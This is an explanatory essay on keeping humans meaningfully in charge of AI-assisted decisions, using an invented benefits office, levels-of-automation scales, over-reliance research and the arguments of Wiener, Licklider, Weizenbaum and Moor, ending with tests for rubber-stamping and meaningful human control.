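# Keeping humans in charge of decisions when AI assists, and the problem of over-reliance

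## Who does what when AI assists a decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies information, analysis or a recommendation, and a person has the formal authority to decide. Examples include a radiologist reading a mammogram with a software-generated category beside it, and a welfare officer consulting an automated eligibility check before granting a benefit. As these systems spread, a common response is that a person should always have the last word. People give this answer most readily in public debate when the stakes are highest, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. The view that people should keep the main role goes further. On this view, they should set the question, weigh the answer and make the decision, not merely approve what a system has produced.

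AI assistance could weaken human control over decisions in two ways. People who usually get good advice from a system may also follow its bad advice, and if they rely on it for long enough, they may lose the ability to work without it. The severity of each risk depends on which part of the work the system does.

Psychologists and engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before modern AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". This approach still influences designers, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says it is a mistake to assume that the two lists will fit together by themselves, with machines taking the structured work and people the ambiguous cases.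 Fitts's list is also of little help with tasks that mix both kinds of work, as most decisions do.

### The steps of a decision

Deciding an application for a welfare benefit involves several steps. Somebody first frames the question, and an office asking "does this household qualify?" will look for different things than one asking "does this file look like fraud?" Somebody then gathers information, such as payslips, tax records and a medical letter, and analyses it, for instance by comparing declared income with recorded income. The next step is the choice to grant or refuse the benefit. The office acts on that choice by paying the money or sending a refusal. A well-run office later reviews a share of its decisions to find out which were wrong.

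The four middle steps correspond to the stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The paper's central point is that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. One benefits office might let software fetch every tax record and leave the rest to its staff. Another might have software fetch the records, work out the household's income and recommend an answer, but have staff issue the payment. Saying only that both offices use "AI in benefits decisions" leaves out most of the difference between them.

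Parasuraman and his co-authors offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the decision needed care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When an officer who once read whole files reads summaries instead, the job becomes checking those summaries, which takes a different skill.

Framing and reviewing fall outside the four stages because the model starts from a given task, but they belong in any account of the main role. An officer who chooses freely between "grant" and "refuse" is still answering a question that someone else chose, and without review nobody learns whether the officer's decisions were good.

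The steps are also hard to separate. A system that only advises has already selected which data count as relevant and drawn inferences from them, as the EDPS points out, so its output depends on a series of smaller decisions. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. The software classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and left officers to choose between custody and rehabilitation. Formally, the tool automated only the analysis, but officers frequently followed its recommendation.

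### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for the degree of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Murky water and poor communication make it hard to steer every movement by hand. One solution is supervisory control, in which a computer on the vehicle runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and steps in from time to time. Sheridan and Verplank ordered the many gradations of this arrangement from one to ten. The table paraphrases the later version of the scale, from the 2000 paper, and shows what each level would mean in a benefits office.

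| Level | What the computer does | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the file alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Grant, refuse, grant in part, ask for documents |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Grant in part, or ask for documents |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The refusal goes out once the officer clicks "yes" |
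| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer receives a notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | The officer sees a few refusals that the software picks |
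| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | The officer has no part in the case |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal, though it looks small. If the officer pays no attention, the refusal is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

A single number rarely describes a whole system, because the scale concerns choosing and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues extended the levels to gathering and analyzing information, so an office can rate near the top for collecting records and at level 1 for making the choice.

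Two parties can also split a single step. They can share it, both working on the same case at the same time, or trade it, with control passing entirely from one to the other. An office shares the choice when the officer and the software both assess every application. It trades the choice when the software settles the simple files and passes the hard ones to the officer, which depends on the software recognising which files are hard. The EDPS gives the example of welfare eligibility, where a system should alert an officer, and where necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict with the declared income or when hardship is undocumented. It adds that automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own competence, so a designer who wants such handovers has to build them in.

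### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents tend to use fewer categories than the ten levels. A *human in the loop* must act in each case before the system's output takes effect, as at level 5 and below. Amazon has reportedly adopted such a rule for software, requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. A *human on the loop*, such as the driver of a semi-autonomous car, watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop or correct it. This corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both approaches and a third, *human in command*, in which people control whether and when an organisation uses the system at all.

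All of these are forms of human oversight, in which a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. But a person in any of these roles may lack the time, knowledge or standing to use that power. A person on the loop usually runs short of time first. The EDPS notes that a human can intervene successfully when an automated system meets an unforeseen situation only if they have enough time to react and an interface that helps them.

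Four terms describe what can go wrong even when the arrangement looks sound. *Over-reliance* is following incorrect AI advice when one's own judgment, or a feasible check, would have given the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the term more broadly for any acceptance of incorrect advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and discount evidence against it, as when drivers follow satellite navigation into a river. *Inertia* is continuing to use or follow AI because it is the established practice, without a new judgment that this is warranted. *Dependence* means that a person or organisation can no longer do the task acceptably without the AI system.

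### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits officer and an AI adviser each assess the same 1,000 applications, answering "grant" or "refuse" without seeing the other's answer. Someone who has all the facts and understands the rules perfectly then marks both sets of answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Officer wrong** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
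| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Working alone, the officer is right in 80% of the 1,000 cases and the AI in 90%. Each case has only two possible answers, so the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the officer is right in 60 cases and only the AI in 160, so they disagree in 220. They agree in the other 780, but both are wrong in 40 of those, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal these errors.

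The officer now sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The office gets 900 cases right if the officer always follows the AI, and 800 if the officer always ignores it. An officer who picked the correct answer in every disagreement would get 740 + 220 = 960 right, more than the officer or the AI would alone, and one who picked the wrong answer every time would get 740. The result depends on how the officer handles those 220 disagreements, and measures of reliance are based on how people handle such disagreements.

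The example treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equal errors, though a wrongful refusal can leave a family without rent money. It also assumes that the correct decision in each case is known. A real office learns of only some of its mistakes, and learns of them late, through appeals and audits. Its managers may therefore not know that the AI is right in 90% of cases, let alone which 60 cases only the officer would get right.

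### AI use and ability in late 2026

Very large numbers of people can now ask an AI for advice. OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, Bloomberg reported on 2 December 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) compares that figure with the company's earlier counts of 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026. More than 100 million customers pay, including both consumers and businesses.

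Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. These monthly totals are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remained below 10%.

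These figures come mostly from the companies themselves, and they count users rather than decisions. A better hint of habit is the finding in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use the chatbot more often, and for a broader range of tasks, over time. The data cover individual plans, so they are limited evidence about a benefits office with a business contract. Products are also taking on more of the steps in a decision. OpenAI is widening access to an agent called Dots, which, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), can search for information, prepare documents and write software by itself through a computer and connected apps. These tasks cover gathering information, analysing it and some of the acting on it.

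The most cited measure of AI ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR little basis for an upper bound.

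Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for anyone who has to act on the result. Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could *reliably* complete tasks that take a programmer around half an hour, at a time when they could already complete tasks that take hours with 50% success.

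The twelve-hour figure dates from February. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is straightforward when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

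In a benefits office, software can check a sum of household income at once, but it may take years to find out whether the office is asking the right question about a household. METR's judgment tasks concern AI research, so they apply to such an office only by analogy. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is largely a matter of deciding what to ask, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

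## The argument that humans should do the main work

The case for keeping people in the main role is much older than today's AI. Most of it comes from three writers in the first decades of computing. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. J. C. R. Licklider was a psychologist who turned to computing. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but together they supply five premises:

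1. A machine answers the question that people put to it and does not say what they should ask.
2. Aims and values are for people to set.
3. Someone must be answerable for a decision.
4. People must notice errors in time to correct them.
5. People can do these things only if they keep practising their judgment.

If all five are true, people should keep the main role even where a machine could produce a decision by itself.

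Writers often confuse two claims, that computers *cannot* do something and that they *ought not* to do it. Better computers can refute the first claim but not the second, which needs a moral reason. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted the book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He objected to giving computers certain tasks at all. Weizenbaum was partly responsible for the misreading, because his book does mix the two kinds of claim. McCarthy (1976) complained in a draft of his review that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them.

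### Premise 1: a machine does not say what to ask

Wiener gave his version of this premise in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. Discussing computers in military decisions, he said he expected armies to train learning machines on war games, which need a formal criterion of victory. With the wrong criterion, he warned, a computer could "win the war technically and destroy everything". It might give its users what they asked for, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". He wanted computers to show what would happen if a government pushed the nuclear button under many different circumstances, and especially when not to push it.

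In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, Wiener illustrated a danger of automation with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple in the story wish on a talisman for £200, and they receive it as a payment from their son's employer after factory machinery kills him. Wiener expected automation to carry out requests just as literally, whatever people had forgotten to mention.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, used the same premise to divide work between people and computers. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. Once a graph was finished, he saw the relation in it immediately. He concluded that computers should take over the preparation.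 People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, define the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and display the results.

Licklider admitted that one man's diary is weak evidence. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of what people then considered their own work, so his division of labor didn't depend on any permanent limit of machines. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed that the partnership between people and machines might last ten years or five hundred.

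His paper also contains an objection to the premise. One of his two main aims was to have computers help frame problems, because he believed that people could not formulate some problems without a computer's help. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that the question is not "What is the answer?" but "What is the question?"

That part of Licklider's programme has largely been achieved. A benefits manager can ask a chatbot what the office should look for in a household's file and get a dozen suggestions, some of which the staff may not have thought of. So the first premise, taken literally, is false. The suggestions may still be poor, as were the evaluations that models designed for METR, but that is a weakness of current models and may not last.

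A narrower claim still holds, because the manager's request was itself a question that somebody chose to ask, and somebody now has to pick from the dozen suggestions. An AI could rank them, but only by a measure of what matters to the office, such as catching fraud or reaching families who don't know they qualify. So once machines can propose questions, the first premise depends on the second.

### Premise 2: aims and values are for people to set

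Suppose the benefits office has software that estimates the probability *p* that a household qualifies. Granting the benefit is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing it is wrong with probability *p*. If a wrongful refusal is *r* times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office minimizes expected harm by granting whenever 1 − *p* is less than *r* × *p*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*).

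If the two errors are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the office should grant the benefit when the chance that a household qualifies is above 50%. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%. A household with a 30% chance of qualifying therefore gets the benefit in the second case but not the first. Even if the software's 30% estimate is as good as any estimate could be, it doesn't determine *r*.

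In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that when machines act too fast for people to intervene, their users had better be sure that they have put in "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. He didn't assume that people know their purposes well, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he argued that a partial view of human purpose had done relatively little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it fully.

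Weizenbaum's claim was stronger, because he thought values enter into individual cases as well as general aims. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Social Science Research Council's short summary of his book, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgment, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. In these terms, an officer decides when checking a household's income against the legal limit, but chooses when considering whether to excuse a missed deadline for a woman who has just fled a violent husband.

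By this argument, a correct answer is not enough to justify giving a decision to a computer. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but said that "they ought not be given such tasks". He added that they might decide correctly in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA and its author, quotes this passage from the book.

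Weizenbaum's fullest reason concerns psychotherapy. He told McCarthy that a patient whose therapist is a machine would come to see himself as a mere object, and that the practice would spread an image of what it means to be human that would do unacceptable harm to human culture. He answered the objection that a machine might cure people by pointing out that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders.

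McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He argued that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality itself. He considered work on a computer psychotherapist premature, but asked whether it would be immoral to attempt one with medicine's usual precautions for testing efficacy and side effects.

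McCarthy's proposal deals with much of the worry. If talking to a machine damages patients' view of themselves, a trial can test for that as a side effect. A trial could easily miss harm to a whole culture, since the control group lives in the same culture. But Weizenbaum stated his belief in this harm with little evidence, at least in his answer to McCarthy. Neither man persuaded the other, and Weizenbaum's last line was "no wonder we talk past one another."

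James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, attacked the claim about bases more directly in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture. Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing lack of information with lack of competence, since a well-informed outsider can decide very well. A computer may be good at treating bacterial infections even though it has never had one. Moor therefore argued that people should test how well a computer decides. They can check its record when right and wrong answers are clear, as in betting on horses, and examine its justifications when they are not, as in grading students. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its reasoning. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

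Moor did accept that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because these are the standards by which we judge every other decision. He thought this would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values, but he seems to have underestimated the restriction. The ratio *r* is a priority between sparing families hardship and protecting public money, and every benefits office applies such a ratio, whether or not anyone has written it down. Many ordinary systems contain similar settings.

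Even so, a legislature or a manager can set *r* once for all applications. Under the second premise, people therefore control the aims, but an officer doesn't have to decide each case. Only Weizenbaum's version of the argument requires that. It rests on a moral view about what people owe one another, and no test of accuracy can confirm that view.

### Premise 3: someone must be answerable

Weizenbaum saw a danger to accountability as early as 1972. In a passage that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves no basis for challenging it. Wiener had already suspected that some people would hand decisions to machines to escape blame for a disastrous choice, by placing the responsibility on a device "which one cannot fully understand but which has a presumed objectivity". He compared this to an army mixing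 blank cartridges into a firing squad's ammunition so that no soldier knows who fired the fatal shot.

Moor disagreed with Weizenbaum about much else but shared this concern. He observed that one cannot sue a computer. Computers may cause harm, but they bear no legal or moral responsibility for it. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only listed the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The announcement hides the person who decided to cut a fifth of the staff.

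But people affected by a decision may care more about whether it is right than whether they can blame someone for it. If the invented benefits office excludes the AI so that an officer can answer for every case, 160 households receive a wrong decision that the AI would have got right, while 60 avoid a mistake that it would have made. Any of the 160 who lose money can say that the office wronged them by not using the better method it had. Moor applied the same reasoning to medicine, arguing that if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than doctors' own, there would be "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide", even if people would rather decide for themselves.

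This is a good argument against unaided human judgment. It is a weaker argument against the premise, because a person can be accountable for a decision without working it out. A hospital director is accountable for choosing a laboratory test that she couldn't carry out herself. Similarly, a manager can adopt the AI's answers as the office's rule and be accountable for that choice. Moor thought that people who delegate decisions to a computer have a continuing duty to ask how its competence has been demonstrated and why, given their values, using it is better than using a person. He also expected economic pressure to stop them from asking.

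Besides accuracy, a household needs reasons it can dispute and someone with the power to change the result. The AI gets 100 of its 1,000 decisions wrong, and a family refused without explanation can't tell whether its case is one of them.

The party held accountable may not need to be an individual. A ministry can pay compensation, publish its error rates and rewrite a faulty rule, and a court can order it to do so, but the officer named on a decision letter can do none of these things. On this view, making a named person responsible for every decision adds little real accountability, and it may leave a junior employee to take the blame for a system that other people bought.

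Wiener's text suggests a reply, since his list of places where people put responsibility to be rid of it includes "human superiors and their policies" as well as chance and machines. An institution can shelter people from blame at least as well as a computer can, and paying compensation does not explain a mistake. For an institution to answer for a decision, someone inside it must be able to find out what went wrong and have the authority to correct it. A reasonable form of the third premise therefore requires an identifiable person to be responsible for each *kind* of decision, but allows a machine to produce the individual results.

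### Premise 4: people must notice errors in time

Wiener made his most original contribution to the argument in a 1960 article. He began by arguing that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee without being more intelligent than people in general. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a draughts program of the time could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener therefore rejected the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, and that people can therefore always interfere with it.

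Wiener next argued that because machines perform many tasks much faster than people, people may understand how a machine did something only long after it has finished. They can still criticise it, but the criticism may come too late to matter. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even with good brakes. Wiener concluded that, to prevent disasters, our understanding of our machines should develop in step with their performance.

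An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because people must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. He also gave the example of a bottle factory run for maximum output. The owner could halt production on any day, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles have piled up and he goes bankrupt. *God and Golem, Inc.* adds that fail-safe devices are useful against dangers people have already recognised but of very little value against others.

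Licklider gave a reason to expect unrecognised dangers. He assigned very improbable situations to people, noting that each is negligible by itself but that the sum of their probabilities is often much too large to neglect. For example, if each of 1,000 different oddities independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a benefits file, almost 10% of files will contain at least one.

The evidence against relying on human correction comes mainly from psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared expert judgment with mechanical formulas as ways of using information about a person to predict, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in almost all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical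 prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often matched the formulas but seldom beat them by much.

Meehl saw that a formula can miss something obvious. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula. But experts make such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from a statistical conclusion, their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones.

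This can happen in the benefits office, where the officer is right in only 27% of disagreements with the AI. Overruling the AI every time would therefore introduce far more errors than it corrected. Overruling improves the results only when the officer is more likely to be right than wrong, which usually requires information the AI lacks, such as the fact that the payslip in the file belongs to a different person with the same name.

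Moor took the objection to its extreme by imagining that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that accidents rise sharply whenever passengers override them. He thought there would then be a persuasive case for making an override practically impossible.

These arguments count against having people correct a machine case by case when they have no information beyond what it has, but not against other ways of catching errors. Moor's example assumes that somebody is counting the accidents, since otherwise nobody could know that overriding the computer makes things worse. That person can withdraw the cars if the figures change, and doesn't need to drive better than the computer to do so. Researchers also had to choose which outcome Meehl's formulas would predict and which facts would go into them, and Dawes considered people much better at picking relevant facts than at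 combining them. A formula that fits past cases can go wrong when conditions change, for instance when a new law alters who qualifies for a benefit, and somebody has to notice when that happens.

Wiener wanted people to take part earlier than that. For translation, he proposed that a machine offer many versions of a sentence and an expert linguist select the best. In medicine, a machine might pick out the facts that matter for a diagnosis, but he saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He thought a medical machine with a fixed, closed policy would sooner or later produce "much ill health and many deaths". Wiener also thought a machine with an expert critic was the best anyone could hope for in translation, but machines now translate a great deal that no expert checks. This does little harm in messages between friends, but Wiener was worried about translations on which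 "momentous issues depend", where even a small chance of error may be too much.

### Premise 5: judgment needs practice

When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said the danger was real and was essentially "intellectual laziness". He expected people to leave decisions to machines out of laziness, cowardice or what he called gadget worship, rather than machines to seize control. If machines ever learned more than people, he said, it would be "because we have ceased to learn". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he told anyone hoping to rest from thinking that the future would make supreme demands on their honesty and intelligence.

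Wiener's argument rests on the view that judgment comes from experience. He told the magazine that an expert is a person with experience, and that nobody was therefore an expert in nuclear war. A benefits officer who has read 5,000 files may sense that something is wrong with the next one before she can say what it is, but a successor who has only approved summaries has had no chance to develop that sense. Wiener also advised people not to depend on computers while they were first testing an idea.

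Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Licklider had no reason to miss the hours he spent plotting graphs, and an office that stops adding up payslips by hand probably loses nothing of value. The premise has to hold only for the abilities that the other four premises depend on, such as framing a question or recognising that an answer can't be right.

The two kinds of work are hard to separate in advance. Licklider once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures before he could see, in a few seconds, what he needed to know. By his own account this work was clerical, and a computer could have done it for him. But by doing it himself he also learned that the six definitions differed. Someone who received only the finished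 chart might have trusted it without knowing that the figures had been converted.

Another objection is that people do need practice to maintain their judgment, but they don't have to get it from live decisions. Airlines use simulators to keep pilots ready for emergencies. A benefits office could likewise have its officers judge old files once a week and let the AI handle the new ones. Officers would stay competent, and no household would get a less accurate decision just so an officer could practice.

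Wiener's remarks on war games show the limits of such exercises. Armies have trained on war games for centuries, but in his view the rules never catch up with the facts of a real war. Exercises rehearse problems their designers already know about. Old benefits files contain the answers the office accepted at the time, including any mistakes it never discovered. Simulated practice is probably good enough for maintaining a known skill, but less good for learning to recognise that circumstances have changed. None of these writers could settle the empirical question of how quickly people lose such abilities when AI does the work. On its own, then, the fifth premise supports giving people regular practice, some of it on real cases, but not having them decide every case.

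### If AI becomes more accurate than people at nearly everything

Licklider was willing to concede that, in the distant future, AI systems would be more accurate than people on almost all questions with checkable answers, and would also suggest better questions to ask. Wiener expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking for a long time, but he allowed that this level might keep rising.

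The first premise would then be false as a claim about machines. People might still want to choose their own questions, but their reason would have to come from the second premise.

The second premise would still hold despite most of this progress, because an answer can only be accurate by some standard, and the ratio *r* is part of that standard. A very capable system might predict which value of *r* the public would choose after long reflection, but somebody would still have to decide that the office should follow the prediction. The premise is harder to defend if moral questions have correct answers, as some people believe, because an AI might then know those answers better than we do. Against that view, the premise has to rest entirely on the "ought" claim that people are entitled to govern themselves, even when they do it less well than a machine would.

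Accuracy wouldn't affect the third premise much either. As long as nobody can hold an AI legally or morally responsible, a person must answer for using it, though not for working out each result.

The fourth would change the most. An officer who corrected individual decisions would nearly always make them worse, so there would no longer be a case for that kind of checking. People would still need to detect failures across the whole system, but this would become harder. If the AI made one error in 10,000 decisions, an office that reviewed 100 random cases a month would find an error about once every eight years. Its staff would probably need other AI systems to help find errors, and would then have to judge whether to trust those systems.

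The fifth premise would apply to fewer people and fewer skills. Those who set the aims, answer for the system and decide whether to stop it would need enough practice to do so competently, but most officers could safely forget how to calculate a household's income. The five premises would then not require a person to decide ordinary applications, unless Weizenbaum was right that some decisions, such as a judge's, are acceptable only when a human makes them.

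## When a human is really the one deciding

The benefits officer whose name is on a refusal letter has formal authority, because the rules give her the right to grant or refuse, but her judgment may have had little effect on the result. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction for companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a manager who has the right to decide but knows less about the options than a subordinate usually approves whatever the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. An officer who relies on software that has processed every file is in much the same position as that manager.

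The software may also have shaped the question the person is deciding. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that AI systems can turn need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, before anyone makes a final decision. For example, an officer who works down a list of households ranked by "fraud risk" does not choose which families come under suspicion.

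*Rubber-stamping* is formally approving something without judging it. It is hard to detect from the paperwork because the signature looks the same whether or not the officer was careful.

### Four tests

Four questions help to show whether the person who signs has decided:

1. Would the outcome have differed if the person had judged otherwise?
2. Did the person have the time and information to judge?
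3. Did the person have the competence to judge?
4. Could the person disagree without penalty?

Almost everyone passes the outcome test on paper, because they have a working "no" button. They fail it in practice when the system has already acted, or when a supervisor reverses every decision that goes against the software's advice. The test also assumes that the person makes a judgment, so someone who could change the outcome but clicks "yes" every time would still pass.

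Frequent agreement with an AI doesn't prove that a person is rubber-stamping. In the invented benefits office, the officer and the AI gave the same answer in 780 of 1,000 cases without seeing each other's work. Suppose the officer now sees the AI's answers first and agrees with 990 of them. At least 210 of the original 220 disagreements have disappeared. In some of those cases the AI may have pointed out something the officer had missed, but the number still roughly shows how strongly the AI affects the results. To get this number, the office needs officers to record their own answers to a sample of cases before they see the AI's.

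Time is easier to measure. An officer with 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, she can read 32 files and has to accept the AI's output on the other 168 without reading them. The manager who set the quota has in effect decided that most files will go unread. The officer also needs information that could contradict the AI. If the software misread a payslip, a summary by the same software will probably repeat the mistake, and she can catch it only by checking the payslip.

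Competence includes knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, discussed both in oral evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). He said that machines that record the heart's electrical activity have printed their own interpretation of the tracing since he qualified in 1998, but the doctor is responsible for reading it. Medical training is long, he said, partly because it covers the limits of such technology. He doubted this arrangement would work for AI systems that cannot explain how they reach an answer.

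Whether a doctor needs to know how an AI reached its reading depends on the task. If she can read the tracing herself, she doesn't need to know, because she can compare the two readings. But if the AI finds signs of disease that no doctor can see in a scan, she has no reading of her own to compare, and she can only judge whether the system has a good record with patients like this one.

Penalties for disagreeing are often informal. An office may require a written explanation for overriding the AI but none for following it, or count the extra minutes against the officer's productivity. An officer who overrides the AI and is wrong takes the blame alone, while one who followed it can blame the system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make relying on automation a rational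 choice for officials. Making overrides somewhat harder is defensible, since the invented officer is right in only 27% of disagreements, and having to give a reason might stop some bad overrides. It becomes a problem when it also deters officers who have good grounds to disagree.

All four tests are matters of degree, but passing the other three cannot make up for clearly failing the one about time and information.

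### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to define real control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

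They began by arguing that being in the loop is not enough. A person may influence one part of a process but not the morally important part, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. Even someone with real influence may be psychologically unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do. These objections match the tests of outcome, time and information, and competence.

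The test about penalties has a basis in the same theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are morally responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a coercive threat doesn't meet this standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the standard from a single person to a system of people and machines, and derived from it two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

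The *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons, so that the result would change to match if either were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers were good, but it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

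A benefits office could check for the same fault by changing one fact at a time in copies of old files. Suppose the legislature wants officials to excuse a late application when the applicant has a good reason. In one copy, a woman missed the deadline because she was in hospital, and in the other because she forgot. If the office refuses both, its system is not responding to a reason the legislature cared about.

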